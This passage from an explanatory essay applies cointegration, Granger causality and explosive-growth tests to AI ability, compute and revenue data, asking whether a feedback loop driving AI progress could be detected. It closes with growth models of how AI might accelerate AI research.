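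Detrending also removes long-run growth, which may be what a feedback loop produced. If revenue pays for a steadily growing stock of chips and the chips steadily improve the models, most of the effect is in the trends, so a correlation of zero between the detrended series would not rule out that loop.

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. For a logarithmic series, this is the growth in each period. A straight trend becomes a constant, which can't affect a correlation, and a random walk turns back into its independent shocks. When Granger and Newbold used the changes in their random walks instead of the levels, false findings fell to between 2% and 10%, close to the intended 5%. They also cite Sheppard's study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962. Spending and the money stock seemed to explain consumption almost perfectly in levels, with a corrected R²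 of 0.99, but they explained nothing in changes, with a corrected R² of −0.03.

Spending and money may still have affected consumption. As Zhu and Xie note, differencing tests whether the changes in two series are related, rather than their levels. If revenue buys chips that arrive a year later, this quarter's growth in revenue need not match this quarter's growth in computing power. An analyst can compare changes at different delays, but a short record has too few data points to test many of them.

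Differencing also magnifies measurement error, since each change contains the errors of two readings. In the tripling example, the true growth is about 0.09 log units a month, but the noise in each monthly change has a standard deviation of 0.42. Even if A and B were really connected and shared every genuine monthly shock, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation between their measured changes would be only about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero with four years of data.

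Granger and Newbold recommended differencing highly persistent series but said this would not always solve the problem. In simulations that added noise to the random walks, tests on the changes still gave false findings about twice as often as they should. Granger and Newbold suggested fitting models to both the levels and the changes, then interpreting the results together. Differencing discards long-run information, and partly to recover it, economists later developed tests for cointegration, a relation in which some combination of wandering series keeps returning to a stable level.

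## What can cointegration and causality tests show about a feedback loop?

Cointegration tests can help distinguish a lasting connection between two wandering series from a coincidence. But series that share a common cause can pass the same tests as series in a feedback loop, and the standard tests don't work when a loop is strong enough to make growth accelerate.

According to Castle and Hendry's *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, Granger came across cointegration while trying to refute Hendry's criticism of Granger and Newbold's work on spurious regressions.

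### Order of integration and cointegration

The order of integration is the number of times an analyst has to difference a series before it becomes stable, meaning that shocks fade and the series keeps returning to its average. A stable series has order zero, written I(0), and a random walk is I(1). If an indicator's growth rate is a random walk, the indicator's logarithm is I(2), because it takes two rounds of differencing to reach the independent shocks.

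*Co-Integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) concentrates on I(1) series. Two such series, *y* and *x*, are cointegrated if some combination *y* − *bx* is I(0). Each can wander any distance, but the gap between *y* and *bx* keeps returning to its average. In the paper's economic data, consumption and income were cointegrated, but wages and prices were not. National output in money terms was cointegrated with one measure of the money supply, M2, but not with two similar measures, M1 and M3. So the result of a cointegration test can depend on which of several plausible indicators an analyst picks.

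### The Engle-Granger procedure

Suppose *y* is the logarithm of an AI company's revenue and *x* is the logarithm of its computing power. The procedure has four steps.

1. Check that each series is I(1). The usual check is a Dickey-Fuller test, which fits Δ*y*ₜ = *c* + *γy*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ, where Δ means the change since the last reading. The coefficient *γ* is zero for a random walk and negative for a series that returns to a stable level. For a series with a trend, the analyst adds a trend term.
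2. Fit the long-run relation *y*ₜ = *a* + *bx*ₜ + *u*ₜ.
3. Take the gaps *u*ₜ between the fitted line and the data, and fit Δ*u*ₜ = *γu*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ, adding past changes in *u* if the errors are still correlated.
4. Divide *γ* by its estimated error. If the result is negative enough, the gaps keep closing and the series are cointegrated.

Step 2 is the kind of regression that Granger and Newbold showed to be misleading. The procedure uses only its estimates of *a* and *b*, not its t-statistics.

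Step 4 needs its own critical values, because step 2 chooses *a* and *b* to make the gaps as small as possible. Even unrelated series then leave gaps that look fairly stable, and the ordinary Dickey-Fuller thresholds would produce too many findings of cointegration. MacKinnon (1990), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, calculated suitable thresholds by simulation. For long samples they are:

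| What the analyst tests | 1% level | 5% level | 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observed series | −3.43 | −2.86 | −2.57 |
| Gaps from a regression with two series | −3.90 | −3.34 | −3.04 |
| Gaps from a regression with four series | −4.64 | −4.10 | −3.81 |

AI indicators need even stricter thresholds because they have drift. MacKinnon warns that the thresholds above can mislead in that case, and suggests adding a time trend to the regression in step 2. The 5% threshold for two series then becomes −3.78 in long samples and about −4.3 with 20 readings. The statistic also changes if computing power is on the left of the equation instead of revenue, so it is worth running the test both ways.

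### Which series closes the gap?

If two series are cointegrated, at least one of them must respond when they drift apart. An error-correction model measures the response. Let *z*ₜ = *y*ₜ − *a* − *bx*ₜ be the gap at time *t*. Leaving out past changes, the model is

Δ*y*ₜ = *g*₁ − *α*₁*z*ₜ₋₁ + shock

Δ*x*ₜ = *g*₂ + *α*₂*z*ₜ₋₁ + shock

The adjustment coefficients, *α*₁ and *α*₂, give the share of last period's gap that each series corrects. Suppose *b* is 1, *α*₁ is 0.2 and *α*₂ is 0.1, and revenue is 0.20 log units above its usual relation to computing power. Over the next quarter revenue grows 0.04 less than it otherwise would and computing power grows 0.02 more, which leaves a gap of 0.14. After another quarter the gap is about half its original size.

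If *α*₂ were zero, only revenue would adjust to the gap, and computing power would not. At least one of the two coefficients must be nonzero, because otherwise nothing would close the gap. Engle and Granger prove that cointegration implies error correction and vice versa. They also show that a model fitted only to the changes in cointegrated series is wrongly specified, because it leaves out *z*, the long-run information lost in differencing.

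A test on an adjustment coefficient can detect cointegration directly, without steps 3 and 4. This test, too, needs special thresholds, which *Distributions of error correction tests for cointegration* (Ericsson and MacKinnon, 2002) provides for small samples.

A system of more than two series may have several long-run relations. Johansen's test estimates the whole system and counts them. For ability, investment, revenue and usage, a count of zero would mean that no combination of the four is stable, and a count of three would mean that all four follow a single wandering trend. The test needs a lot of data because each extra lag in a four-series system adds 16 coefficients.

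### Granger causality

A series X Granger-causes a series Y if X's past values improve forecasts of Y that already use Y's own past values. X can therefore help predict Y without causing it. For example, if a company orders chips because it expects to sell more next year, chip orders will predict revenue even though the expected revenue caused the orders.

The usual Granger causality test can give false results when the series are nonstationary. A variant by Toda and Yamamoto avoids this by adding extra lags. If the forecasting equation needs two lags of each series, and the series are at most I(1), the analyst fits three lags but tests only the coefficients on the first two. The usual critical values are then valid in large samples, whether or not the series are cointegrated.

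The spare lag is a problem in a short record because it leaves fewer usable readings and adds coefficients to estimate. Five years of quarterly data give 20 readings, of which 17 are usable after three lags. Each equation then has seven coefficients if there are two series and 13 if there are four.

### Three invented systems

Suppose we generate two indicators, A and B, in three ways, so we know exactly how each system works. All values are logarithms, and *g* is average growth per quarter.

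- **Independent trends.** A and B are separate random walks with drift. Each grows by *g* plus its own shock.
- **Common cause.** A third series, C, is a random walk with drift. A and B each equal C plus their own short-lived noise, and neither affects the other.
- **Mutual feedback.** A and B each grow by *g* plus a shock, but when A is above B, A grows more slowly and B grows faster, by 0.2 of the gap.

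With a long enough record, the tests should usually return these results:

| Test | Independent trends | Common cause | Mutual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of levels | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Engle-Granger | not cointegrated | cointegrated | cointegrated |
| Johansen: number of relations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Error correction | neither adjusts | both adjust | both adjust |
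| Granger causality | neither direction | both directions | both directions |

Cointegration and causality tests distinguish independent trends from trends linked by a common cause or by mutual feedback, which a correlation cannot do. But they give the same results for both kinds of link.

A common cause produces cointegration because subtracting B from A removes C and leaves only the difference between their short-lived noise terms, which is stable. It also makes each series appear to adjust toward the other. Suppose noise made A unusually high last quarter. The noise fades, so A tends to grow less than usual this quarter, just as it would if B were pulling it back. If the noise is equally large in both series, regressing each series' growth on last quarter's gap gives adjustment coefficients of one half for both.

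Granger causality appears for a similar reason. A and B are like two inaccurate thermometers in the same room. Yesterday's reading from one improves the forecast of the other's reading today, because two readings give a better estimate of the temperature than one, although neither thermometer heats the room.

A delay can make a common cause look like one-way causation. Suppose cheaper computing improves AI models at once but takes a quarter to make them cheap enough for wide use. If there is little noise, ability will predict usage but not the reverse, and only usage will seem to adjust. An analyst would probably conclude that better models attract users, even though neither affects the other here.

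Measuring the common cause, C, can help an analyst distinguish it from a feedback loop. With C in the system, Johansen's test should find two relations instead of one, and B should no longer help to predict A. But this works fully only if the analyst chooses the right C and measures it with little error. Some candidates, such as better algorithms, may be part of the loop.

Fixed trends can also produce a false positive. In the earlier example of two unrelated indicators that triple every year, A and B have independent noise around fixed trends. A − B is therefore stable, and steps 2 to 4 of the Engle-Granger procedure would indicate cointegration even though the indicators are unconnected. Only step 1, which checks whether each series is a random walk, can prevent this error, and a few years of data are seldom enough to tell.

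The feedback in the table also doesn't speed up growth. A 10% jump in A eventually leaves both series about 5% higher, and both keep growing at the average rate *g*. So even proof that this kind of loop exists would not be evidence of a fast takeoff.

### When the loop is strong enough to accelerate

Acceleration sustains itself if the loop's gain is above one, so that a shock comes back larger than it started. Suppose each trip round the loop multiplies the shock by 1.2. An extra 0.10 in the logarithm of ability becomes 0.12, then 0.144, then about 0.173. Differencing doesn't make such a series stationary, because its changes (0.02, 0.024, 0.029) also grow by a factor of 1.2. The series therefore has no order of integration, and statisticians call it explosive. A milder acceleration, in which the growth rate drifts upwards, gives an I(2) series.

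The standard tests assume that the series are I(1). Engle and Granger note that cointegration could in principle extend to explosive series if they all had the same explosive root (the multiplier of 1.2 here), but they leave that case aside. The Dickey-Fuller test in step 1 rejects a random walk only when *γ* is strongly negative, and an explosive series has a positive *γ*. The test would therefore not reject, and an analyst would treat the series as an ordinary random walk and continue with a procedure that doesn't apply.

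A right-tailed test looks for strongly positive values of *γ* instead. Phillips, Shi and Yu designed the best-known version to detect bubbles in asset prices. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and says that central banks around the world now use it. Because an explosive episode may be short, the test runs the Dickey-Fuller regression over many stretches of the data. For each end date it keeps the largest statistic from any start date. An episode begins when that statistic rises above its critical value and ends when it falls back below.

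For AI data, the test needs logarithms, because revenue that doubles every year satisfies *y*ₜ = 2*y*ₜ₋₁ and is therefore explosive in dollars even though its growth rate is constant. In logarithms, steady growth does not register as explosive, but acceleration can. The test also needs a reasonable number of readings. The usual rule sets the shortest stretch at a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√*T* of the *T* readings, so each stretch in a 20-quarter record would cover at least eight quarters.

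Even a clear positive result would not establish the cause. Chen and colleagues simulated share prices with no bubble, adding only a new technology whose boost to dividend growth fades as adoption is completed. At the 5% level, the test was positive for explosive growth in 93% of samples when they used detrended prices and in all samples when they used the ratio of prices to dividends. When they removed the technology's exact contribution, the false positive rate fell to the intended 5% or below.

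A temporary boost, such as the arrival of reasoning models or a few years of unusually generous funding, could have the same effect on an AI indicator, bending its logarithmic chart upwards without a feedback loop. The right-tailed test therefore tests only for acceleration, and evidence about the loop has to come from elsewhere.

### Cointegration in AI and robotics patents

Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, used the Engle-Granger procedure to test for cointegration between patents in core AI, traditional robots and robots that use AI. They tested each pair for China, the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea, using patents from 1980 to 2018. They found strong cointegration between core AI and robots that use AI in China and little in the United States, which they attribute to China's state-led system of innovation.

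They don't state which critical values they used, but many of their significance levels look closer to those for one observed series than to those for estimated gaps. For two series and this length of record, MacKinnon's formula gives −4.20 at the 1% level, −3.50 at 5% and −3.16 at 10%. These are some of the results by place of filing:

| Pair of patent series | Statistic | Level reported | Level on MacKinnon's values |
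|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI and AI-enhanced robots | −5.07 | 1% | 1% |
| Europe: AI and traditional robots | −4.54 | 1% | 1% |
| Japan: AI and AI-enhanced robots | −3.60 | 5% | 5% |
| China: AI-enhanced and traditional robots | −3.50 | 1% | 5%, only just |
| United States: AI-enhanced and traditional robots | −3.37 | 5% | 10% |
| World: AI-enhanced and traditional robots | −3.11 | 5% | not significant |

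The main Chinese result still holds, but Guidetti and colleagues ran more than 130 such tests across countries and types of technology, so about seven would be significant at the 5% level by chance if no patent series were related.

Some of the results also contradict one another. If AI patents are cointegrated with AI-enhanced robots, and AI-enhanced robots with traditional robots, then AI patents must be cointegrated with traditional robots too, because combining two stable gaps gives a third stable gap. In China the tests support the first two relations but not the third, for which the statistic is only −1.58. Europe has the same problem with a different pair. In each region at least one of the three results must be wrong, or the relations must have changed over time. This makes it risky to read much into the contrast between China and the United States, which depends on treating a failure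 to detect cointegration as evidence that there is none.

A common cause is also plausible. Guidetti and colleagues divide their counts by total patenting, which should remove the effect of a general boom in patents. It wouldn't remove the effect of a policy that favours both AI and robotics, such as China's industrial plans of 2011 and 2015. The paper lists those plans as milestones near the dates when patenting changed pace. It also acknowledges that its results do not identify what drives the shared movement.

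### Technology and NASDAQ prices

Chen and colleagues use cointegration to help test whether the rise in technology shares since 2020 is a bubble. They relate the NASDAQ share index to three measures of technology: IT investment, productivity and patent grants. They fit the relation to 2006–2019, extend it to 2020–2025, and apply the right-tailed test to the gap between actual and fitted prices. The statistic is −0.28, far below the 10% threshold of 1.81, so they find no explosive growth beyond what technology accounts for.

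The fitted relation has an R² of 0.91, which is unremarkable for series with trends. The important question is whether the four series are cointegrated. Chen and colleagues conclude that they are, at the 1% level, because their test statistic of −2.67 is below the cutoff of −2.58.

That threshold is wrong. It matches MacKinnon's value for a single observed series tested without a constant, which MacKinnon advises against because the assumptions are so unrealistic. For the gaps from a regression with four series and 165 readings, MacKinnon's formula gives −4.75 at the 1% level, −4.16 at 5% and −3.86 at 10%. The statistic of −2.67 is not close to any of these and would fail even the more lenient thresholds for two series.

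So the test gives no good evidence of cointegration, and the relation could be spurious. If it is, the fitted prices for 2020–2025 are little more than an extrapolation of old trends. The test could have missed real cointegration, but the adjustment still depends on a relation that the data haven't established.

The conclusion about the index may still be right, because two other results don't depend on cointegration. Chen and colleagues found no explosive episode in 2020–2025 when they applied the right-tailed test to the unadjusted index. A version that fits the relation to changes instead of levels also gave no significant result. However, the unadjusted share prices of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla all showed explosive growth, with Nvidia's the strongest. After an adjustment for each company's revenue and research spending, Tesla's was the only one of the four that still did,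 but Apple's now did too.

For anyone looking for a feedback loop, the adjustment has a further drawback, which Chen and colleagues set out clearly. High share prices can pay for more research and investment, which then raise the technology measures. If *k* is the part of a bubble that feeds through in this way, subtracting the fitted prices leaves only

remaining signal = (1 − *k*) × bubble

With *k* at 0.6, the test would have only 40% of the bubble left to detect. A positive result would therefore be convincing, but a negative one could mean that the loop was strong enough to escape detection. Similarly, if AI spending made Nvidia's revenue and share price accelerate together, adjusting for revenue would remove the acceleration.

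Chen and colleagues also tested for this feedback using Granger causality, and found no sign that share returns predicted the technology measures during the suspected bubbles. This is some evidence against a quick, strong effect of share prices on technology. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the measures cover IT investment and patents across the whole economy, and patents take a long time to grant.

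### Short records and changing relations

These tests often miss real relations. Engle and Granger tried seven tests on simulated cointegrated series with 100 readings. The best test detected the relation only 20% of the time when a tenth of any gap closed each period, and 66% of the time when a fifth did.

The chance of detecting cointegration depends roughly on the number of readings multiplied by the share of the gap that closes between them. With 20 quarterly readings, half of any gap would have to close every quarter to give even a 20% chance. AI companies probably adjust more slowly, since it takes time to order chips and build data centres. Monthly readings would hardly help, because there would be three times as many but only about a third as much of the gap would close between readings.

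A connection between two indicators is harder to detect if the relation between them changes. Suppose revenue always follows computing power, but revenue per chip doubles halfway through the period because coding agents become popular. A line fitted to the whole period will run above the data in the first half and below it in the second. The gap between the line and the data will cross zero about once, as it might for unrelated random walks, so the test will probably miss a connection that was there throughout.

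Both applications show signs of such changes. Guidetti and colleagues found that patenting changed pace in many fields around 2010–2011 and again in 2015, but their equation for each pair has a single slope for the whole period. Chen and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that their coefficients were constant, both for the AI period and for the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Their coefficient on IT investment was 0.46 in the fit to 1975–1990 and 2.14 in the fit to 2006–2019. For the dot-com boom, they found leftover explosive growth at the 10% level when the fitting period ended in 1990, but not when it ended in 1988 or 1992.

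An analyst can allow the relation to shift at a chosen date, but choosing that date after looking at the data makes a false finding more likely. A shift midway through a five-year record also leaves only about ten quarterly readings on each side.

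## What remains when the trend is taken out of the AI data?

Ability, investment in computing and revenue each have enough published readings to fill a half-yearly table from mid-2023 to mid-2026. Its seven dates are far too few for an informative cointegration test, since Engle and Granger's best test often missed real relations even with 100 readings. The table does illustrate what happens to a near-perfect correlation in published AI data once the trend is removed.

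### Seven readings of three indicators

Computing power is in millions of Nvidia H100 equivalents and revenue is in billions of dollars a year. Natural logarithms are in brackets, and "est." marks values that involve interpolation or extrapolation.

| End of | Best ECI score | Computing power | Revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 126.2 | 0.64 (−0.45) | 0.74 est. (−0.30) |
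| December 2023 | 126.2 | 1.57 (0.45) | 2.1 (0.74) |
| June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.62 (1.29) | 3.8 est. (1.34) |
| December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.88 (1.93) | 6.5 (1.87) |
| June 2025 | 147.5 | 12.6 (2.53) | 13 (2.56) |
| December 2025 | 155.1 | 20.6 est. (3.03) | 30 (3.40) |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 32.8 est. (3.49) | 89 est. (4.49) |

For each date, the ability column gives the highest score of any model released by then, using the scores Epoch AI had calculated by 1 September 2026. GPT-4 has the highest score on the first two dates, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, but Epoch AI changed the index's method that month, so the new score may not be comparable.

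The computing column is a running total of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales since the start of 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100 equivalents by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. It counts chips when they are delivered, which may be before anyone switches them on, and doesn't subtract retired ones. The complete quarterly estimates end in September 2025, when the total was 16.5 million H100 equivalents. The December 2025 value is three times the December 2024 value, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. The June 2026 value is the June 2025 total multiplied by 2.6, the one-year growth from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. This assumes that the rate fits those twelve months. If sales in early 2026 were instead 2.5 times those of a year earlier, in line with Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity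 is doubling every 9 months*, the June 2026 total would be about 35 million.

Revenue is the annualised run rate. The three December values come from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*. For June 2025, Efrati, in *'AI Native' Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue*, gives $10 billion for OpenAI and $3 billion for Anthropic. The other three values involve interpolation at a constant growth rate:

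- June 2023 places OpenAI at $0.68 billion, between $210 million at the start of the year and $1 billion in late August. Extending Anthropic's later growth backwards adds about $0.06 billion.
- June 2024 is OpenAI's reported $3.4 billion plus $0.36 billion for Anthropic, which lies between $100 million in October 2023 and $875 million in January 2025. These reports, like those for 2023, are in Epoch AI's collection.
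- June 2026 lies three-quarters of the way from $55 billion at the end of March to the $105 billion that You and Bye give for August, treating the gap as four months.

### Correlations of levels and of changes

The correlation between two columns *x* and *y* is

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the ECI and the logarithm of computing power, this gives

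*r* = 117.7 / √(1,263.8 × 12.05) = 0.95

The other two pairs correlate at 0.97 and 0.98. Most people who hadn't read the previous two sections would conclude from these numbers that the indicators are closely connected.

But each column also correlates with the date, at between 0.98 and 0.99. If the departures from the three trend lines were unrelated, the correlations between the columns would be 0.97, 0.97 and 0.99. The actual correlations are no higher, so they are no evidence of a connection beyond the shared trend.

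Subtracting each reading from the next gives the half-yearly changes:

| Half-year | ECI points | Log computing power | Log revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| First half of 2024 | 3.8 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Second half of 2024 | 12.7 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| First half of 2025 | 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Second half of 2025 | 7.6 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| First half of 2026 | 7.4 | 0.46 | 1.09 |

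The average change is 6.05 points for the ECI and 0.657 for computing power. In the second half of 2023 the ECI change was 6.05 below its average and the computing change was 0.243 above, and multiplying the two gives −1.47. The products for the later half-years are −0.41, −0.11, +0.07, −0.24 and −0.27, which brings the total to −2.43. The correlation is therefore

*r* = −2.43 / √(91.7 × 0.1595) = −0.64

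The same calculation for every pair, along with the correlations left after subtracting a straight line from each column, gives:

| Pair | Levels | Straight trends subtracted | Half-yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI and computing power | 0.95 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| ECI and revenue | 0.97 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Computing power and revenue | 0.98 | −0.35 | −0.15 |

After differencing, all the strong positive correlations turn negative. Taken literally, the levels imply that ten times the computing power goes with a gain of 22 ECI points, and the changes imply a loss of 35. The loss appears because the growth of computing power fell in every half-year while ECI gains were mostly larger after mid-2024, not because more computing power makes models worse. The changes still have trends, now in opposite directions, so differencing has reversed the misleading correlation instead of removing it.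 Differencing a second time would leave only five numbers.

Part of the slowdown in the growth of computing power also comes from how it is counted. The running total starts at zero in January 2022, which exaggerates early growth. Epoch AI's estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, and without those chips the change for the first half of that year would be 0.68 instead of 0.84.

### How little six changes can establish

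Ronald Fisher's transformation gives a rough margin of error for a correlation. It converts *r* to a quantity *z*, whose standard error depends only on the number of observations *n*:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), standard error = 1/√(*n* − 3)

With six changes, the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.577, so a 95% interval extends 1.13 either side of *z*. If the changes in two indicators had correlated at 0.8, *z* would have been 1.10, with an interval from −0.03 to 2.23. Converted back to correlations, that interval runs from −0.03 to 0.98, so even a correlation of 0.8 would not quite rule out zero.

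The observed correlations are weaker, and their intervals are wider:

- ECI and computing power: −0.96 to 0.36
- ECI and revenue: −0.92 to 0.58
- Computing power and revenue: −0.86 to 0.75

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that each change is independent of the last. Even if the changes were independent, it would take 16 half-yearly changes, or eight years of data, to distinguish a true correlation of about 0.5 from zero. A correlation of 0.3 would take 22 years.

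The correlation between changes in computing power and revenue is sensitive to small choices in building the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's revenue grew 13.8× a year between March and December 2023. Working back from the end of that year at this rate, instead of interpolating between reports, lowers the combined revenue figure for June 2023 from $0.74 billion to about $0.60 billion. This change moves the correlation from −0.15 to +0.08. Dropping the second half of 2023 moves it to −0.77.

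The correlation also depends on the release date of a single model. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If it had come out three weeks later, the best ECI score at the end of 2024 would have been 136.6, and the changes before and after that point would have been 6.6 and 10.9 instead of 12.7 and 4.8. The correlation with computing power would have gone from −0.64 to −0.80 without any change in the models' capabilities.

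Matching changes in the same half-year may be the wrong comparison, since a feedback loop takes time. If each change is paired with the next indicator's change six months later, all three correlations round the loop are positive: 0.34 from ability to revenue, 0.47 from revenue to computing power and 0.07 from computing power to ability. These are weak evidence of a loop, because there are now only five pairs and the interval for the largest correlation runs from −0.70 to 0.96. With so little data, an analyst who chooses the delay after seeing the results can get almost any answer.

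### Comparing models released in the same period

A better way to remove the trend is to compare many models that came out at about the same time. Models released in the same year differ enormously in training compute, and the passage of time can't explain those differences. The number of models also grows much faster than the number of half-years.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the units of text used in training). If *y* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, their equation is

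ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* · log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which stretches out the scale near 0% and 100%. The period effect is a separate adjustment for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. It accounts for anything that raised all models' scores from one period to the next, such as a newly published training method. The developer effect accounts for a company being consistently better at training models. The estimate of *β* therefore comes from comparing larger and smaller models from the same period and, loosely speaking, the same developer.

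Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. This is good evidence that training compute and ability are not linked just because both have risen over time.

Based on the period effects, matching a late model's score with the methods of the first period would have taken 7.5 times the compute, which equals about 0.7 on the study's scale (0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5). Over the same time, the training compute of the top-scoring models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, which added about 2.9. That is why Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

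Compute matters much less away from the frontier. It accounts for 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among major developers. After adjusting for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile with 41 times more compute. By the end of the period, the smallest major-developer model able to reach a fixed, low score needed one-fiftieth of the compute that the first one did.

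The coefficient of 0.79 is uncertain for several reasons. Nine to twelve months is a long period in this field, and if later models within it were both larger and better trained, the coefficient still includes some of the trend. Companies may also put their best data and most careful tuning into their largest models. They can also test methods on small models and save the big training runs for those that work, which would make compute look more effective than it is. Outsiders have to estimate the size of closed models, which adds error.

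I would be more cautious still about extending the frontier result to 2026.

The top-scoring model in the study's last period is GPT-4.5, which does not use extended reasoning. It scores five points lower on the ECI than o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. The 80–90% figure therefore describes the frontier of ordinary language models before extended reasoning, the method behind the recent gains, had spread. Kaplan's correction to the estimates for Claude models also supports this reading.

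### When better algorithms need more computing power

The equation also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models by the same factor, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, and they say a full account of that progress would have to include scale-dependence. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025) for the possibility that a shortage of training compute could hold back ability.

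An invented example shows why this matters for the coefficient. Suppose an old method and a new one perform equally well at 10²² operations, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.6 to the log-odds with the old method and 0.8 with the new one.

| Training compute | Old method | New method | Extra compute the old method needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0 | 0 | none |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.6× |
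| 10²⁶ | 2.4 | 3.2 | 22× |

Tests of the new method would show no benefit in small models but a 22-fold improvement at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Now suppose a company moves from the old method at 10²⁴ to the new method at 10²⁶, a gain of 2.0. More compute alone would have given 1.2, and the new method alone would have given 0.4. The remaining 0.4 requires both. An equation with a single compute coefficient has no separate term for this joint gain, so the compute coefficient may include much of it.

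The 0.79 is therefore best read as the return to compute given the methods developers were using at the time. It doesn't measure what the return would be if algorithms stopped improving, or how much progress better algorithms would bring if compute stopped growing. The latter matters more for whether an acceleration could sustain itself.

### Which links survive?

Only one link in the proposed loop, from training compute to ability, still clearly holds when the trend is removed. But the evidence for it concerns the compute used to train individual models, while the half-yearly table measures the world's installed chips, most of which are used for other purposes.

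The link from ability to revenue remains untested in these data. You and Bye distinguish revenue growth due to better models from growth due to diffusion, as more customers adopt existing models. They expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. If so, a better model could affect revenue over several years, and half-yearly changes would miss most of the effect. A test closer to what Mertens and colleagues did would compare companies within the same quarter to see whether those with the largest gains in ability also gained the most revenue.

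The companies' spending records show that revenue pays for some computing power, but the table is badly suited to measuring how much because it compares the revenue of two companies with the whole world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock, and investors paid for part of the growth in both.

None of the three series measures the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The loop could be strong or weak without changing any correlation in the table. Estimating its strength requires data on how much research AI systems do and how much that work speeds up progress.

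## When does a feedback loop make growth accelerate?

Economists who study how AI might speed up AI research usually start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent models adapt it. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which is higher when they need less computing power to reach a given ability, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

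progress per year = *δ* × *L*ᵃ × *A*ᵖ

The constant *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *a* is usually below one, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *p* describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones, and dividing both sides by *A* makes its role clearer:

growth rate = *δ* × *L*ᵃ × *A*ᵖ⁻¹

If research labour stays constant, then as *A* rises, its growth rate falls when *p* is below one, stays the same when *p* is one, and rises when *p* is above one. All three cases in the table start at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which would multiply *A* by about 2.7 each year if it held steady.

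| Exponent *p* | Growth rate after a tenfold rise | Time for the first tenfold rise | Time for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% a year | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 100% a year | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 | 158% a year | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |

With an exponent of 1.2, each tenfold rise takes 37% less time than the last, and under the equation *A* reaches infinity after five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Something the equation leaves out would have to limit growth first. He also shows that growth can accelerate forever without *A* reaching infinity at any finite date, for example if progress per year is proportional to *A* log *A*.

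According to Cunningham and colleagues, *p* is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research. AI could change this by supplying the research labour. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number that can run, so *L* rises in proportion to *A* and the exponent on *A* becomes *p* + *a*. With *p* at 0.4 and *a* at 0.8, progress would slow with a fixed number of human researchers but accelerate with AI researchers.

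### Why a loop can leave the lines straight

Today humans still do much of the research, and companies keep adding staff and chips. Suppose these outside inputs alone would make algorithmic efficiency grow at a rate *g*₀. Better AI then adds to the research effort, which adds *r* times the actual growth rate, where *r* is the loop gain. In steady growth,

*g* = *g*₀ + *rg*, so *g* = *g*₀ / (1 − *r*)

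If outside inputs alone would produce growth of 30% a year, a feedback loop with a gain of 0.5 raises that to 60%, and a gain of 0.8 raises it to 150%. The growth rate is higher in both cases but still constant, so the line on a logarithmic chart is straight.

A straight line therefore neither proves nor rules out a loop. Growth of 60% a year could come entirely from outside inputs, or from outside growth of 30% and a gain of 0.5. These two cases would diverge if the outside inputs stopped growing. Progress would slow without a loop, provided *p* is below one, and would slow less quickly with a gain of 0.5. It would keep accelerating only with a gain above one, in which case the formula for steady growth would no longer apply.

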